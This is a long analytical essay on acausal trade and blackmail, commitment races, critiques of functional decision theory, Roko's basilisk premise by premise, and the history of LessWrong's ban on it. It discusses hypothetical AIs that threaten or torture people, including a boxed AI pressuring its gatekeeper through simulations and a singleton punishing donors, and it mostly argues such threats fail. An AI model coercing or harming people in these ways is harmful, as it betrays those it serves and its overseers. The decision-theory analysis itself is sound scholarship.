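Each AI's choice must also depend on its prediction of the other. An AI can keep the full 10 by doing nothing if the other will do the favour whatever happens, and it loses 1 by doing the favour if the other never will. Both must also gain from the trade. If doing the favour lost the giver 12 and was still worth only 10 to the recipient, neither would want to trade.

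The mutual prediction also creates a technical problem. If the first AI simulates the second while the second simulates the first, neither simulation may ever finish. Drescher noticed this about Newcomb's Predictor, which has to avoid simulating itself. The AIs need some shortcut, such as a proof about how the other's program behaves.

People are far from meeting these conditions with each other, let alone with a superintelligence. Drescher hoped that a weaker connection between people's choices would still justify cooperation, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question. Later writers have applied the idea to cooperation between civilizations that will never meet in a very large universe.

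### From trade to threats

An acausal threat replaces the favour with a punishment. The threatener never delivers a message. The target gives in because it predicts that the threatener would punish a refusal, and the threatener adopts the policy of punishing refusals because it predicts that the target will respond by giving in. Armstrong's boxed AI made an ordinary threat, since it told Dave what it would do. Roko's AI would have to influence people before it existed, so it could only make an acausal threat.

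In his March 2010 post, Armstrong analyzed blackmail with a story about a Baron and a Countess who have had an affair. He based it on a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. If the Baron reveals the affair, they each lose 100. If the Countess pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The Baron has four possible tactics and works out the Countess's best reply to each.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Result for Baron | Result for Countess |
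|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she does not pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Never reveal | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Do not pay | −100 | −100 |

The Baron chooses the first tactic. Because the Countess pays, he never has to reveal anything, so it does not matter how much revealing would hurt him. Armstrong pointed out that the Baron could add a promise to burn down his own palace without being any worse off, provided he could really commit to doing it.

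The Baron wins because he works out how the Countess will respond to each of his tactics, while she treats his tactic as fixed. Several commenters asked why she could not resolve never to pay. If she did, and the Baron knew it, his best option would be to keep quiet, and neither would lose anything. One reply was that the model only showed that a countess who reasons in this particular way is vulnerable, not that every countess is. Another commenter thought Armstrong had assumed away the hardest part of such conflicts, which is convincing anyone that you will do something you would clearly rather not do.

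If refusing protects the Countess, she might adopt a policy of accepting good trades and ignoring all threats. But she would have to be able to tell them apart. A commenter under Armstrong's post cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who defined a threat as a claim that someone will do something that makes both of you worse off unless you comply. The Baron's blackmail fits this definition, since revealing the affair would hurt both him and the Countess.

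Other cases are harder. Suppose a newspaper has the story, would make 5 by printing it, and offers to drop it for 10. The newspaper was going to print the story anyway, so the offer makes the Countess better off, and a policy of never paying would cost her 100 to save 10. Now suppose the newspaper would lose money by printing the story and wrote it only to get her to pay. It could send her the same letter, but this time a known policy of never paying would have protected her.

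To tell the two apart, she has to know what the newspaper would have done if she had been unable to pay. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, tries to define this default. It suggests that an agent's default might be whatever behaviour spends fewer resources merely as a means to something else, but admits that the answer isn't clear. One participant in these discussions thought the default was partly moral. On this view, selling food to a starving family is extortion if you ought to have given it to them. If that is right, two agents with different morals may disagree about whether one has threatened the other.

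### A policy of refusing

Even if the Countess can recognize a threat, it is not obvious that she should refuse. Suppose the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 if punished. Most threateners are opportunists, who make a threat only if they expect it to work. But a share e of threateners will punish anyone who refuses, even if they knew beforehand that the target would.

A known complier loses 10 to every threatener. Opportunists don't threaten a known refuser, who loses 100 to each threatener who punishes regardless. If e is the share of threateners who punish regardless, the refuser loses 100e on average, so refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.1. At 2 per cent, a refuser loses an average of 2, compared with 10 for a complier. At 30 per cent, the refuser loses 30 and complying is better.

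The threshold is the loss from complying divided by the loss from being punished, so it falls as the punishment gets worse. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000,000, refusing is better only if fewer than one threatener in 100,000 would punish regardless. The threats in these discussions often involve vast amounts of torture, so refusing is better only if such threateners are extremely rare. There is some reason to think they are. As several people said of Armstrong's boxed AI, punishing a refusal gains the threatener nothing, so only an agent that valued the punishment for its own sake, or had bound itself to carry it out, would do it.

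The calculation also assumes threateners know the target's policy. Suppose an opportunist recognizes a refuser with probability k, and otherwise mistakes her for a complier, threatens her, and carries out the threat when she refuses. Even if e is zero, she now loses 100(1 − k) on average, so refusing is better only when k is above 0.9. If half of the opportunists she refuses turn out to be bluffing, k only has to be above 0.8. Even that is demanding among humans, who can announce that they never give in and then give in.

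An acausal threatener can reach its target only by predicting her. If it can predict her well enough to know that she would give in, it should also be able to tell if she would not. If it cannot predict her at all, her choice has no bearing on what it does, and she has no reason to comply.

### Racing to commit

So far, e has been fixed, but threateners can change it. An opportunist who binds himself, before learning anything about the target, to punish every refusal joins the share who punish regardless. If enough opportunists do this, e rises above the threshold and the target does better to comply, which makes binding oneself profitable. But if the target has already bound herself to refuse, a threatener who binds himself to punish will have to spend resources on a punishment that gains him nothing. Each side therefore wants to bind itself before the other does.

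Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could cause a disaster. He considers agents that judge acts only by their future consequences. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to any credible threat that someone else has already made, regardless of how it came about. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver who first throws out the steering wheel where the other can see it wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

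Whether an agent commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on what each agent has learned about the other before committing, not on clock time. An AI that exists a thousand years after another could still commit first if it did so before working out what the earlier one had done. This gives an agent a reason to commit while it still knows very little, which is when it is most likely to make a mistake. Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless would be like making a great many commitments at once. He had once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to it.

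In his main example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they use different mathematical rules for dividing a gain fairly. The first regards any demand for more than the share given by the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war. A policy of refusing threats can therefore cause the conflict it was meant to prevent if the two sides disagree about what a threat is.

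One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents would collectively do better to wait and learn more, but each gains by committing before the others. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that humans find it hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas an AI could do so by editing its code, and that an AI might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He was not certain that the problem was serious, and described his claims as strong but weakly held. In a September 2020 edit, he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

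The argument is persuasive about agents that are clever enough to commit themselves but not wise enough to wait. It is less clear that a superintelligence would be like this. An agent could commit only to refusing clear cases of extortion and leave other cases open until it knew more. This would avoid the war in Kokotajlo's example but leave the agent exposed to any threat it had not yet classified.

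### Criticism of functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a successor to TDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your decision carries out, everywhere that function is computed. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He later published an edited version of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*.

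Schwarz thinks FDT has absurd implications for blackmail. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and you can no longer choose not to be in this situation.

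The example supports Schwarz less than it seems to, because here too refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the blackmailer must wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. Against a less reliable blackmailer, FDT recommends paying the dollar. The two sides still disagree about blackmailers who meet the threshold, and Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would grant.

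He also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. They are blackmailed less often, but when they are blackmailed, they lose more than followers of causal decision theory. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that did well over its whole life might prefer FDT, but not in a world where someone punished agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems where the outcome depends only on how an agent behaves or would behave, which seems to exclude cases where someone punishes agents for the theory they use.

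It does not so clearly exclude another of his cases. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. According to FDT, you should therefore have the child, even though you already exist. The case closely resembles Drescher's transparent boxes, so someone who would leave the $1,000 in that case should probably also accept the misery of having a child.

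Schwarz suggests that changing what agents care about could also make them resist blackmail. If someone is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, causal decision theory also tells them to refuse. A later post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, offers a related answer to people who find the advice to refuse absurd. It says that you refuse to pay in order to cooperate with your past self, who would have wanted you to be someone who refuses. The recommendations stay the same, but the reason for following them no longer has to come from decision theory. This makes refusing easier to understand, though a person who feels no loyalty to their past self still has no reason to refuse.

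Schwarz's most technical objection is harder to answer. To use FDT, you have to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, which is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By those rules, if the function's output had been to take both boxes, box B would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for deciding what would follow from such a supposition, and nobody has since found one that is widely accepted. Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" was a placeholder for the same missing method. The answer seems clear enough without it for an exact copy, but when a human being and a superintelligence merely reason in somewhat similar ways, nobody can yet calculate whether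 the choice of one has any bearing on the choice of the other.

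## Roko's argument, premise by premise

Roko's argument depends on such a link between donors alive in 2010 and an AI that did not yet exist. He posted it on 23 July 2010 as *Solutions to the Altruist's Burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so later writers have worked from copies. Even *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, an academic journal article, cites a screenshot on RationalWiki for Yudkowsky's reply. RationalWiki's own article, *Roko's basilisk*, reprints the central paragraph and gives the fullest account of the rest.

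### What Roko wrote

Roko imagined that humanity gets what the Institute hoped for, a "singleton" (a single AI powerful enough to run the world) that acts on coherent extrapolated volition. He raised the "ominous possibility" that this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing them. If donors foresaw the punishment, they would give more, making the AI more likely to come about. Roko guessed that the less generous half of the people then working on existential risk might end up in a living hell, while everyone who had ignored the problem enjoyed a world of fun and plenty.

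The AI would spare people who had never thought about existential risk, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not foresee it. Roko also thought that worrying about the punishment made it more likely, since someone who gives more out of fear shows that the threat works on them. He called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

In RationalWiki's explanation of the reasoning, more than 150,000 people die every day that the AI does not exist, so the AI might consider itself obliged to use any incentive that would bring it into existence sooner. It might simulate donors to predict what they will do, then punish the simulations to influence the originals. RationalWiki also reports that people at the Institute were already discussing something similar, so Roko may not have been the first to think of it.

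The day before, Roko had written in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* that there was no selfish incentive to give. An AI that punished donors for giving too little would supply one, though he did not welcome the idea.

### The lottery ticket

The "solution" in Roko's title was to buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation, everything that quantum chance allows happens in some branch of history, so if you buy a ticket, some version of you wins. Roko suggested that if you have firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research, you have kept your side of the bargain with the AI. This would presumably also protect the versions of you who lose. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

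The scheme also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, an idea that SL4 members had developed from Nelson's proposal three years earlier.

Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. The winner could fund the Institute for a hundred years at its 2011 level of spending. But averaged over all the branches, the ticket raises only 50 cents, so donating the dollar directly would do twice as much for the cause.

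A quantum gamble can guarantee a good outcome in at least one branch, which an ordinary gamble may not. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* gives the example of someone who knows that either investing in AI or not investing in it would make a catastrophe 98 per cent likely, and that the other choice would be safe, but has no idea which is which. If they toss an ordinary coin, the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent, and humanity may not survive anywhere. If they let a quantum event decide, the average chance is still 49 per cent, but humanity is sure to survive in one of the two branches. This matters only to someone who specifically wants at least one good branch to exist. Roko's ticket similarly guarantees one very rich donor somewhere, provided that quantum chance affects the draw.

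Buying a lottery ticket is a poor defence against punishment, though, because an AI clever enough to make the threat would have no reason to accept it. The threat is meant to get people to give more. If the AI accepted a pledge that raises nothing in 99,999,999 out of every 100 million branches, frightened donors could all buy tickets and keep the rest of their money.

### Three errors in popular versions

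Roko's AI is the benevolent one that the Institute wanted to build, and most people would be delighted with the world it made. His argument is disturbing because the punishment comes from an AI that works as planned. Many people know the story only from retellings in which the AI is hostile. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for example, people must choose between helping to create an AI that will make them obsolete and risking eternal punishment by it. The name "basilisk" refers to the idea, which supposedly harms anyone who learns of it, though some retellings call the AI itself "Basilisk".

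Roko argued that an AI built on CEV might torture people, and that nobody should therefore build one. He wanted to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When a commenter told him that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates and would not bring in money, Roko agreed and said that he was on the side of the mob. People often say, wrongly, that he wanted his readers to donate. The popular version of his argument keeps the claim about torture but concludes that everyone had better help.

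RationalWiki's introduction makes the same mistake when it says the basilisk suggests people should support the development of such AIs, though the article reports Roko's actual proposal further down. The post is easy to misread this way because Roko also discussed how individual donors might protect themselves. But the error presents his criticism of the Institute's plan as an attempt to extort money for it.

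In Roko's post, the AI uses simulations to predict and punish people who know they are outside the simulation. People tend to combine his argument with Armstrong's story about the AI in the box, and say that you should obey because you may already be inside the AI's simulation. According to RationalWiki, Roko did not use this argument.

### Premise 1: someone will build this AI

Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong. The full argument has six premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

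The first premise is that someone will build a superintelligence that acts on CEV. This was reasonable to discuss in 2010, but it is one very specific design among a huge number of possible ones. When a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko asked why it should be so small and added that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10⁴⁸ lives in expectation, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would still save 10³⁹.

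This calculation does not make the AI any more likely, and it gives little support to the threat. Anyone who accepts the calculation already has an overwhelming reason to give everything they have to preventing extinction, whether or not an AI will punish them. Someone who is afraid only for themselves will not be swayed by the 10⁵⁰ lives, and may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of torture.

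People can also make the premise false by choosing a different design. Yudkowsky later wrote that if he expected an AI to torture people who had not helped, he "would just build a different AI instead". One frightened donor cannot rely on this, since others may build the original design anyway. But the people most likely to build such an AI were the ones it would threaten, so they had an unusually strong reason to change the design.

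### Premise 2: it can identify or re-create them

If the AI arrives while the donors are alive, it does not need to copy anyone. Roko probably had this case in mind, at least in part, because his central paragraph is about the fate of "current existential risk reducers" and does not mention copies. The AI would have to find out how much each of them gave, how much they could have given, and what they knew about the risks. It could learn much of this from bank records and years of forum posts.

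Donors who have died are much harder to punish. RationalWiki argues that the information needed to re-create them accurately would no longer exist, and that recovering it would require reversing entropy. This seems right about anything that left no trace, and Armstrong's AI would have the same problem rebuilding Dave from what he typed.

A defender of the premise can reply that a rough copy might be enough, and it might be for predicting whether someone would donate. But people have less reason to think of a copy as themselves the less it resembles them, so the AI may be able to predict people it cannot effectively threaten.

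### Premise 3: they have reason to care

Threatening to punish copies raises a question of personal identity that threatening to torture people in their own lifetimes does not. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), the West Coast Stat Views blogger asks readers to imagine that someone might build a computer simulation in which a character based on them is tortured. The blogger accepts that it is unsettling to think the character might be conscious, but does not see why it should matter much that it has the reader's name.

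Someone who thinks of a person as a pattern will answer that the character *is* you. The blog quotes Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which explains the threat this way, as equivalent to bringing you back to life. RationalWiki suggests that people partly choose this view of identity, and that those who choose it give a lot of power to anyone who can copy them. If you reject this view, RationalWiki argues, you will not mind the punishment, so the AI has no incentive to carry it out.

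That goes too far, because some donors may still be alive when the AI arrives, and people give in to threats against strangers out of compassion.

Adding the argument that Roko left out could also frighten a completely selfish person who rejects the pattern view. If the AI will run thousands of simulations of donors deciding how much to give, a donor who cannot tell whether they are in one has a selfish reason to be generous. But the copies must then be indistinguishable from the originals, which makes the previous premise harder to satisfy. The added argument still does not explain why the AI would run the simulations.

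### Premise 4: expecting punishment changes what they do

Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He replied that it had already given one person at the Institute terrible nightmares. His example is evidence that the idea could frighten someone, but not that it could get them to donate.

Fear could easily have cost the Institute money. Roko himself responded to the threat by siding with the mob. The Institute was spending around $500,000 a year, so if ten frightened donors each gave an extra $5,000, its budget would grow by a tenth. But if the same fear drove away one donor as generous as the investor who had recently given $250,000, it would lose five times what those ten had added.

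Nobody has shown that the threat's average effect would be positive. A small positive effect might be enough for the AI, and at the Institute's size, a handful of committed donors could have provided it. But the AI would have to threaten everyone who had thought about the matter, including people who respond to threats by doing the opposite.

### Premise 5: the AI gains by following through

Suppose Ann decides in 2010 how much to give, and someone builds the AI in 2050. Torturing her then cannot change what she gave or make the AI arrive sooner, and it uses resources that the AI could use for something else. Commenters under Roko's post made this objection, and West Coast Stat Views treats it as too obvious to discuss. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not torture Ann, and if she knew this, she would have nothing to fear.

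Roko answers that the AI may have *precommitted* to punishing Ann. The best support for this comes from cases like counterfactual mugging, in which an agent does better by being disposed to accept a loss even when accepting it achieves nothing. Scott Alexander points out on his blog Slate Star Codex that most people who hear the problem are not tempted to pay, but that you would probably want an AI you were designing to pay. Punishing Ann might be similar. It achieves nothing in 2050, but an AI with a policy of punishing people like Ann might receive more help in 2010.

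In counterfactual mugging, the predictor knows what the AI would do, and this connects the payment to the prize. But in Roko's argument, only Ann can make that connection, and her donation has to depend on what the AI will really do. If she would be equally afraid whether or not the AI was going to punish her, its policy makes no difference to what she gives.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let a be the share of donors who give everything if the AI is going to punish the others, and b the share who give everything if it isn't. Let V be the value to the AI of one more full donation, and C the cost of punishing one person. Compared with never punishing anyone, a policy of punishment is then worth, per donor:

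(a − b) × V − (1 − a) × C

If 150,000 people die each day, an AI that could prevent every death would save about 104 lives by arriving one minute earlier. So suppose that one full donation is worth 100 lives to the AI, and that it considers punishing one person as bad as ten deaths.

| What donors can do | a | b | Value of punishing, in lives per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell what the AI will do, and give out of fear | 0.30 | 0.10 | +13 |
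| Only guess what the AI will do | 0.30 | 0.30 | −7 |
| Tell what the AI will do, and turn against it | 0.05 | 0.10 | −14.5 |

If the AI is going to punish people, donors in the second row are as frightened as those in the first, and as many of them give everything. But they would have given the same amount to an AI that never punished anyone, so the AI does better not to punish them. Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that an AI able to influence people in this way would much prefer them to believe in the punishment without having to use any resources to carry it out. If Ann follows this reasoning, she should stop being afraid unless she has some way to check what the AI will do.

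Someone who has thought about a future superintelligence has almost certainly not modelled it well enough for it to blackmail her. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a person. People predict each other fairly well because they can use their own minds as a guide. If they try this with a superintelligence, they will mostly make up stories based on their own fears.

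The LessWrong user Mitchell Porter used a story to show how many conditions must hold for an acausal threat to work. In the story, a man called Tom and an AI called Egbert never meet. Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert knows about Tom only because it has chosen to simulate a possible person who happens to be like him, and Tom knows about Egbert only because he happened to imagine an AI obsessed with him and with Sheckley. The threat works only if Tom also takes this daydream seriously enough to buy the books.

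The strongest reply is that Ann doesn't need to understand the AI's whole mind. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will beat them even if they can't predict any of the champion's moves. Similarly, Ann might work out that punishing her is the correct policy, and conclude that any sufficiently intelligent AI will work this out too. Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to target people who had considered the argument, because they would be better at modelling the AI.

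But a beginner has plenty of evidence about chess champions and knows what counts as winning, whereas Ann has no evidence about superintelligences, and specialists disagree about the decision theory she would have to use. Yudkowsky had not finished stating his own in 2010. The AI also has most reason to mislead Ann about the very fact she needs. If the correct policy for her is to refuse threats, an AI that works this out will see that threatening her is pointless.

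High stakes can't make up for an extremely weak link between Ann and the AI unless we know that a is larger than b. If V is 10⁵⁰ lives and a is larger by even one part in a trillion, the AI would gain from punishing people. But people who could tell that the AI was going to torture donors might give less or try to stop anyone from building it, as in the third row of the table, and then a huge V would make the AI's loss from punishment enormous. Nobody knows which of these tiny effects would be stronger.

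It is also unclear who would make the commitment. The AI can't make it before it exists. Its builders could program it to punish, but then they would have to want an AI that tortures their own supporters. Otherwise, the AI would have to adopt the policy after it exists, because its decision theory requires it to act as if it had committed itself earlier. This version depends entirely on Ann's ability to predict the policy.

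### Premise 6: its values permit it

A simple utilitarian might consider the punishment worthwhile. If the threat brought the AI forward by one day, it would save 150,000 people. If there were a thousand knowing donors and the AI punished the less generous half, 500 people would suffer. Unless each person's suffering was more than 300 times as bad as a death, the threat would do more good than harm.

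An AI built on CEV, however, would follow humanity's improved wishes, which might not be to maximize a total. Most people think it is wrong to torture someone for giving only half of their income to charity. Yudkowsky thought there was a roughly zero probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it, and that an AI that did so would not be Friendly.

Roko could reply that this is true by definition and does not tell us what a real machine running CEV would do. People have often approved of harsh punishments, and many have believed in a just God who sends people to hell. It is hard to be certain that they would all abandon these views if they knew more. This reply has some force as a criticism of CEV, because nobody had specified the procedure well enough to say what it would permit. But it shows only that punishment is possible, and the rest of Roko's argument depends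 on punishment being likely enough to worry about.

In 2013 the science fiction writer Charles Stross argued that if a Friendly AI develops by repeatedly improving a simple "seed" program, people alive today will have only a very indirect role in its existence. He compared punishing them for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not having the foresight to avoid having children. If their role is that indirect, their donations probably make little difference either, so even an AI that cares only about incentives, and not about blame, has less to gain from frightening them.

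RationalWiki also points out that if the AI can re-create dead donors to punish them, it should be able to re-create the people who died before it could save them. On the pattern view, this would bring those people back, so the delay would have done much less harm and the AI would have less reason to punish anyone for it. This is a good objection to the version with copies, but it does not apply to an AI that can only punish the living.

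RationalWiki also notes that the AI could not be sure its own world was real. It might be in a test of whether it would torture people once it had the power. Nelson hoped to give a rogue AI this kind of doubt. Such doubt might make the AI more cautious, but only if it expected the testers to disapprove of torture.

### What a repaired version would need

Most of these premises are easier to defend if the AI punishes people in their own lifetime. It would not need to copy anyone, and its victims would not need an unusual view of personal identity. But it would still have no reason to punish them unless people in the past could predict what it would do.

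The simplest repair is for the builders to announce the rule in advance. They could publish a program that punishes anyone who refuses to help, and prove that the finished AI will run it. Ann would then have good evidence of what the AI was going to do, and could use it to decide whether to donate. But this would be an ordinary threat by the builders, for which the police could arrest them, and it would not require timeless decision theory. The AI would also no longer be the one in Roko's post, whose builders only wanted to carry out humanity's wishes.

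The argument can also be made with an AI in Ann's place. If an early AI could read the exact program of a later one, it might know for certain that the later AI would punish it for failing to help. This version answers most of the objections about prediction. The early AI might still refuse all threats, and nobody has proved whether an agent that follows timeless or updateless decision theory would give in to this one. That remains a serious question in decision theory, but no human donor is in the early AI's position.

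Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles to the argument but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had already described. Others therefore cannot judge how strong the undisclosed obstacles are. The published objections are enough on their own to defeat the version in Roko's post.

The AI could also offer rewards. Roko's post did not suggest this, according to RationalWiki, but some people have since added it. A benevolent AI would have fewer scruples about rewarding people than about torturing them, and people who refuse to give in to threats could still accept a reward. Donors would still have to predict whether the AI would reward them, since it would already have their money by the time the reward was due. If the AI gave everyone a wonderful life anyway, as Roko expected it to do for people who had never thought about the matter, it might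 have little more to offer donors.

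## The deletion, the ban and how the story spread

Most of Yudkowsky's published objections to Roko's argument date from 2014, but he first responded in July 2010 with a comment that began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He thought the obvious policy was to accept all "positive" acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. But nobody had formally proved that this policy worked, and until somebody did, he wanted people to avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in such detail.

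According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He banned the topic, warned that he would also ban comments about it, and ended with "KILLTHREAD", the old SL4 command for stopping a discussion.

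Roko left the site and deleted everything he had posted there. In December 2010 he returned briefly under the name Formallyknownasroko and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

By then the ban had started a separate quarrel. In September, a user who had been helping the Institute wrote that censorship was a "hot button" issue and that the affair had made the people there look like "scary-cult-like-weirdos". By December the same user was threatening to make the end of the world very slightly more likely every time a moderator censored a post. The user would do this by emailing right-wing bloggers, hoping they would help get some harmful regulation passed.

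LessWrong users took this threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in. It was an ordinary threat made in public, and he responded as he had told Roko to respond to acausal ones. Refusing was still a risk, since the user might have sent the emails anyway.

### The name and the ban

In David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988), a terrorist called Robbo paints a picture on a wall. The human mind cannot cope with the picture, and anyone who sees it dies. Langford called such images basilisks, after the legendary creature that kills with a look. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out the resemblance in a comment under Roko's post.

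For some months, people mostly called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The user cousin_it used the phrase "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011, in a comment on the draft of a book about ethics and superintelligence, and it had become a popular Google search by late 2012. The comparison to Langford's basilisk makes Roko's argument sound more dangerous than it is. Langford's picture kills anyone who looks at it, whatever they believe, while Roko's AI would first have to exist and then want to punish people who had read the post.

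LessWrong's moderators searched the site for discussions of the basilisk and left pages full of the words "comment deleted". Users who still wanted to discuss it wrote about it indirectly. One asked in December 2010 whether the site should have a public censorship policy, and another posted a story about aliens landing. In July 2012 the New York news site BetaBeat published an article about the city's futurists, and moderators deleted part of the LessWrong discussion about it too.

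About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and joined the argument. RationalWiki complains that he kept telling people they were wrong but wouldn't explain why, because he said an explanation might be dangerous. LessWrong kept its ban until October 2015.

### Three reasons to delete a post

LessWrong's own article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, describes the ban as part of a general policy against spreading information hazards. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard account of these, defines them as risks that arise when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

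Bostrom distinguished many kinds of information hazard. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The bare idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, since it can set people working on the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many publicly known facts would be most useful to an attacker. Information can also harm the person who has it, by making them a target or making them miserable.

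Roko's post could fall under several of these headings, depending on what one thinks of the argument. A moderator might have deleted it for any of three reasons:

- The argument is sound, so reading it puts people in danger.
- The argument fails as Roko wrote it, but somebody might repair it.
- The argument frightens people, whether or not any version of it works.

If Roko's argument was sound, knowing about it would make a person a target. If it was flawed but repairable, it would be an idea hazard. If it was false and merely upsetting, it would not meet Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. LessWrong defines a basilisk more broadly, as any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it.

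These reasons call for different behaviour. A moderator who thinks the argument is sound should remove it as quietly as possible. One who fears a repaired version should stop people from improving the argument in public, but could allow refutations of the original and ask a few willing specialists to look for stronger versions in private. If the main problem is that readers are upset, the moderator should post the best refutations where frightened readers will find them. Yudkowsky's response suited none of these aims very well, because he scolded Roko in public and deleted the refutations along with everything else.

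### What Yudkowsky said in 2010 and 2014

In August 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that Roko's post had caught him "flatfooted in surprise". Roko believed he had thought of an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had heard it, and had promptly put it on the public Internet. Yudkowsky was indignant that anyone would do this, whether or not the idea was right. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and that he should have added lengthy disclaimers that yelling did not mean agreeing. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

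| Possible reason for the deletion | What he wrote in July 2010 | What he wrote in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | He hoped that it was false | He had never believed it, and put the chance that a Friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it at about zero |
| A repaired version might be sound | People should not think about distant blackmailers in detail until someone has proved that ignoring them works | He was afraid that some unknown variant might be a real hazard |
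| Readers are being distressed | Damage to readers was enough to justify the deletion | Spreading a potential hazard is "a crappy thing to do to someone" |

Critics on LessWrong did not think this settled the matter. One argued that Yudkowsky had been scared and must have believed that someone could develop Roko's idea into a correct argument, even if Roko hadn't. Another complained that his explanations had varied. The more innocuous one was that he was protecting people who found the subject upsetting, but his original comment implied that discussing it could make it easier for a superintelligence to blackmail them.

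Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky on LessWrong in 2015, replied that the fear of a repaired version was no secret, since Yudkowsky had described it himself. Another defender pointed out that nobody could prove every version would fail, because some might rely on decision theories that no one had invented yet. He guessed, stressing that it was only a guess, that Yudkowsky had felt he was losing control of the situation and panicked, perhaps also fearing for the Institute's reputation if frightened people gave up their jobs or savings.

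The two accounts seem mostly compatible. In 2010 Yudkowsky already hoped the argument was false and wrote that the theory needed to rule it out was unfinished. But his 2010 notice emphasized the damage to readers, while the explanation Bensinger quoted in 2015 depends more on the possibility of a stronger argument. Critics are right that Yudkowsky's first comment treated acausal blackmail as a real possibility, but this does not show that he expected Roko's particular AI to torture anyone. One of his defenders later conceded that the 2010 comment was ambiguous, and most readers who found it in a screenshot had no reason to choose the more charitable interpretation.

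Bensinger criticized how Yudkowsky handled the post. He argued that if someone might be able to repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If no one could, or once a repair began to seem unlikely, Bensinger thought a continuing ban was a poor way to teach people how to handle real hazards.

In the comments, one user compared the ban to the precautions of a good programmer, who assumes that a program may have security holes even when he can't see any. He also mentioned German nuclear power stations, where even office workers are trained not to cut themselves on paper, because the industry wants everyone to take safety seriously. His opponent answered that the way to find security holes is to let many experts examine the code, and that secret code is likely to have more of them. The first user replied that you don't have to run a program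 you don't intend to use, and that a public discussion is like running an untested program on a critical system.

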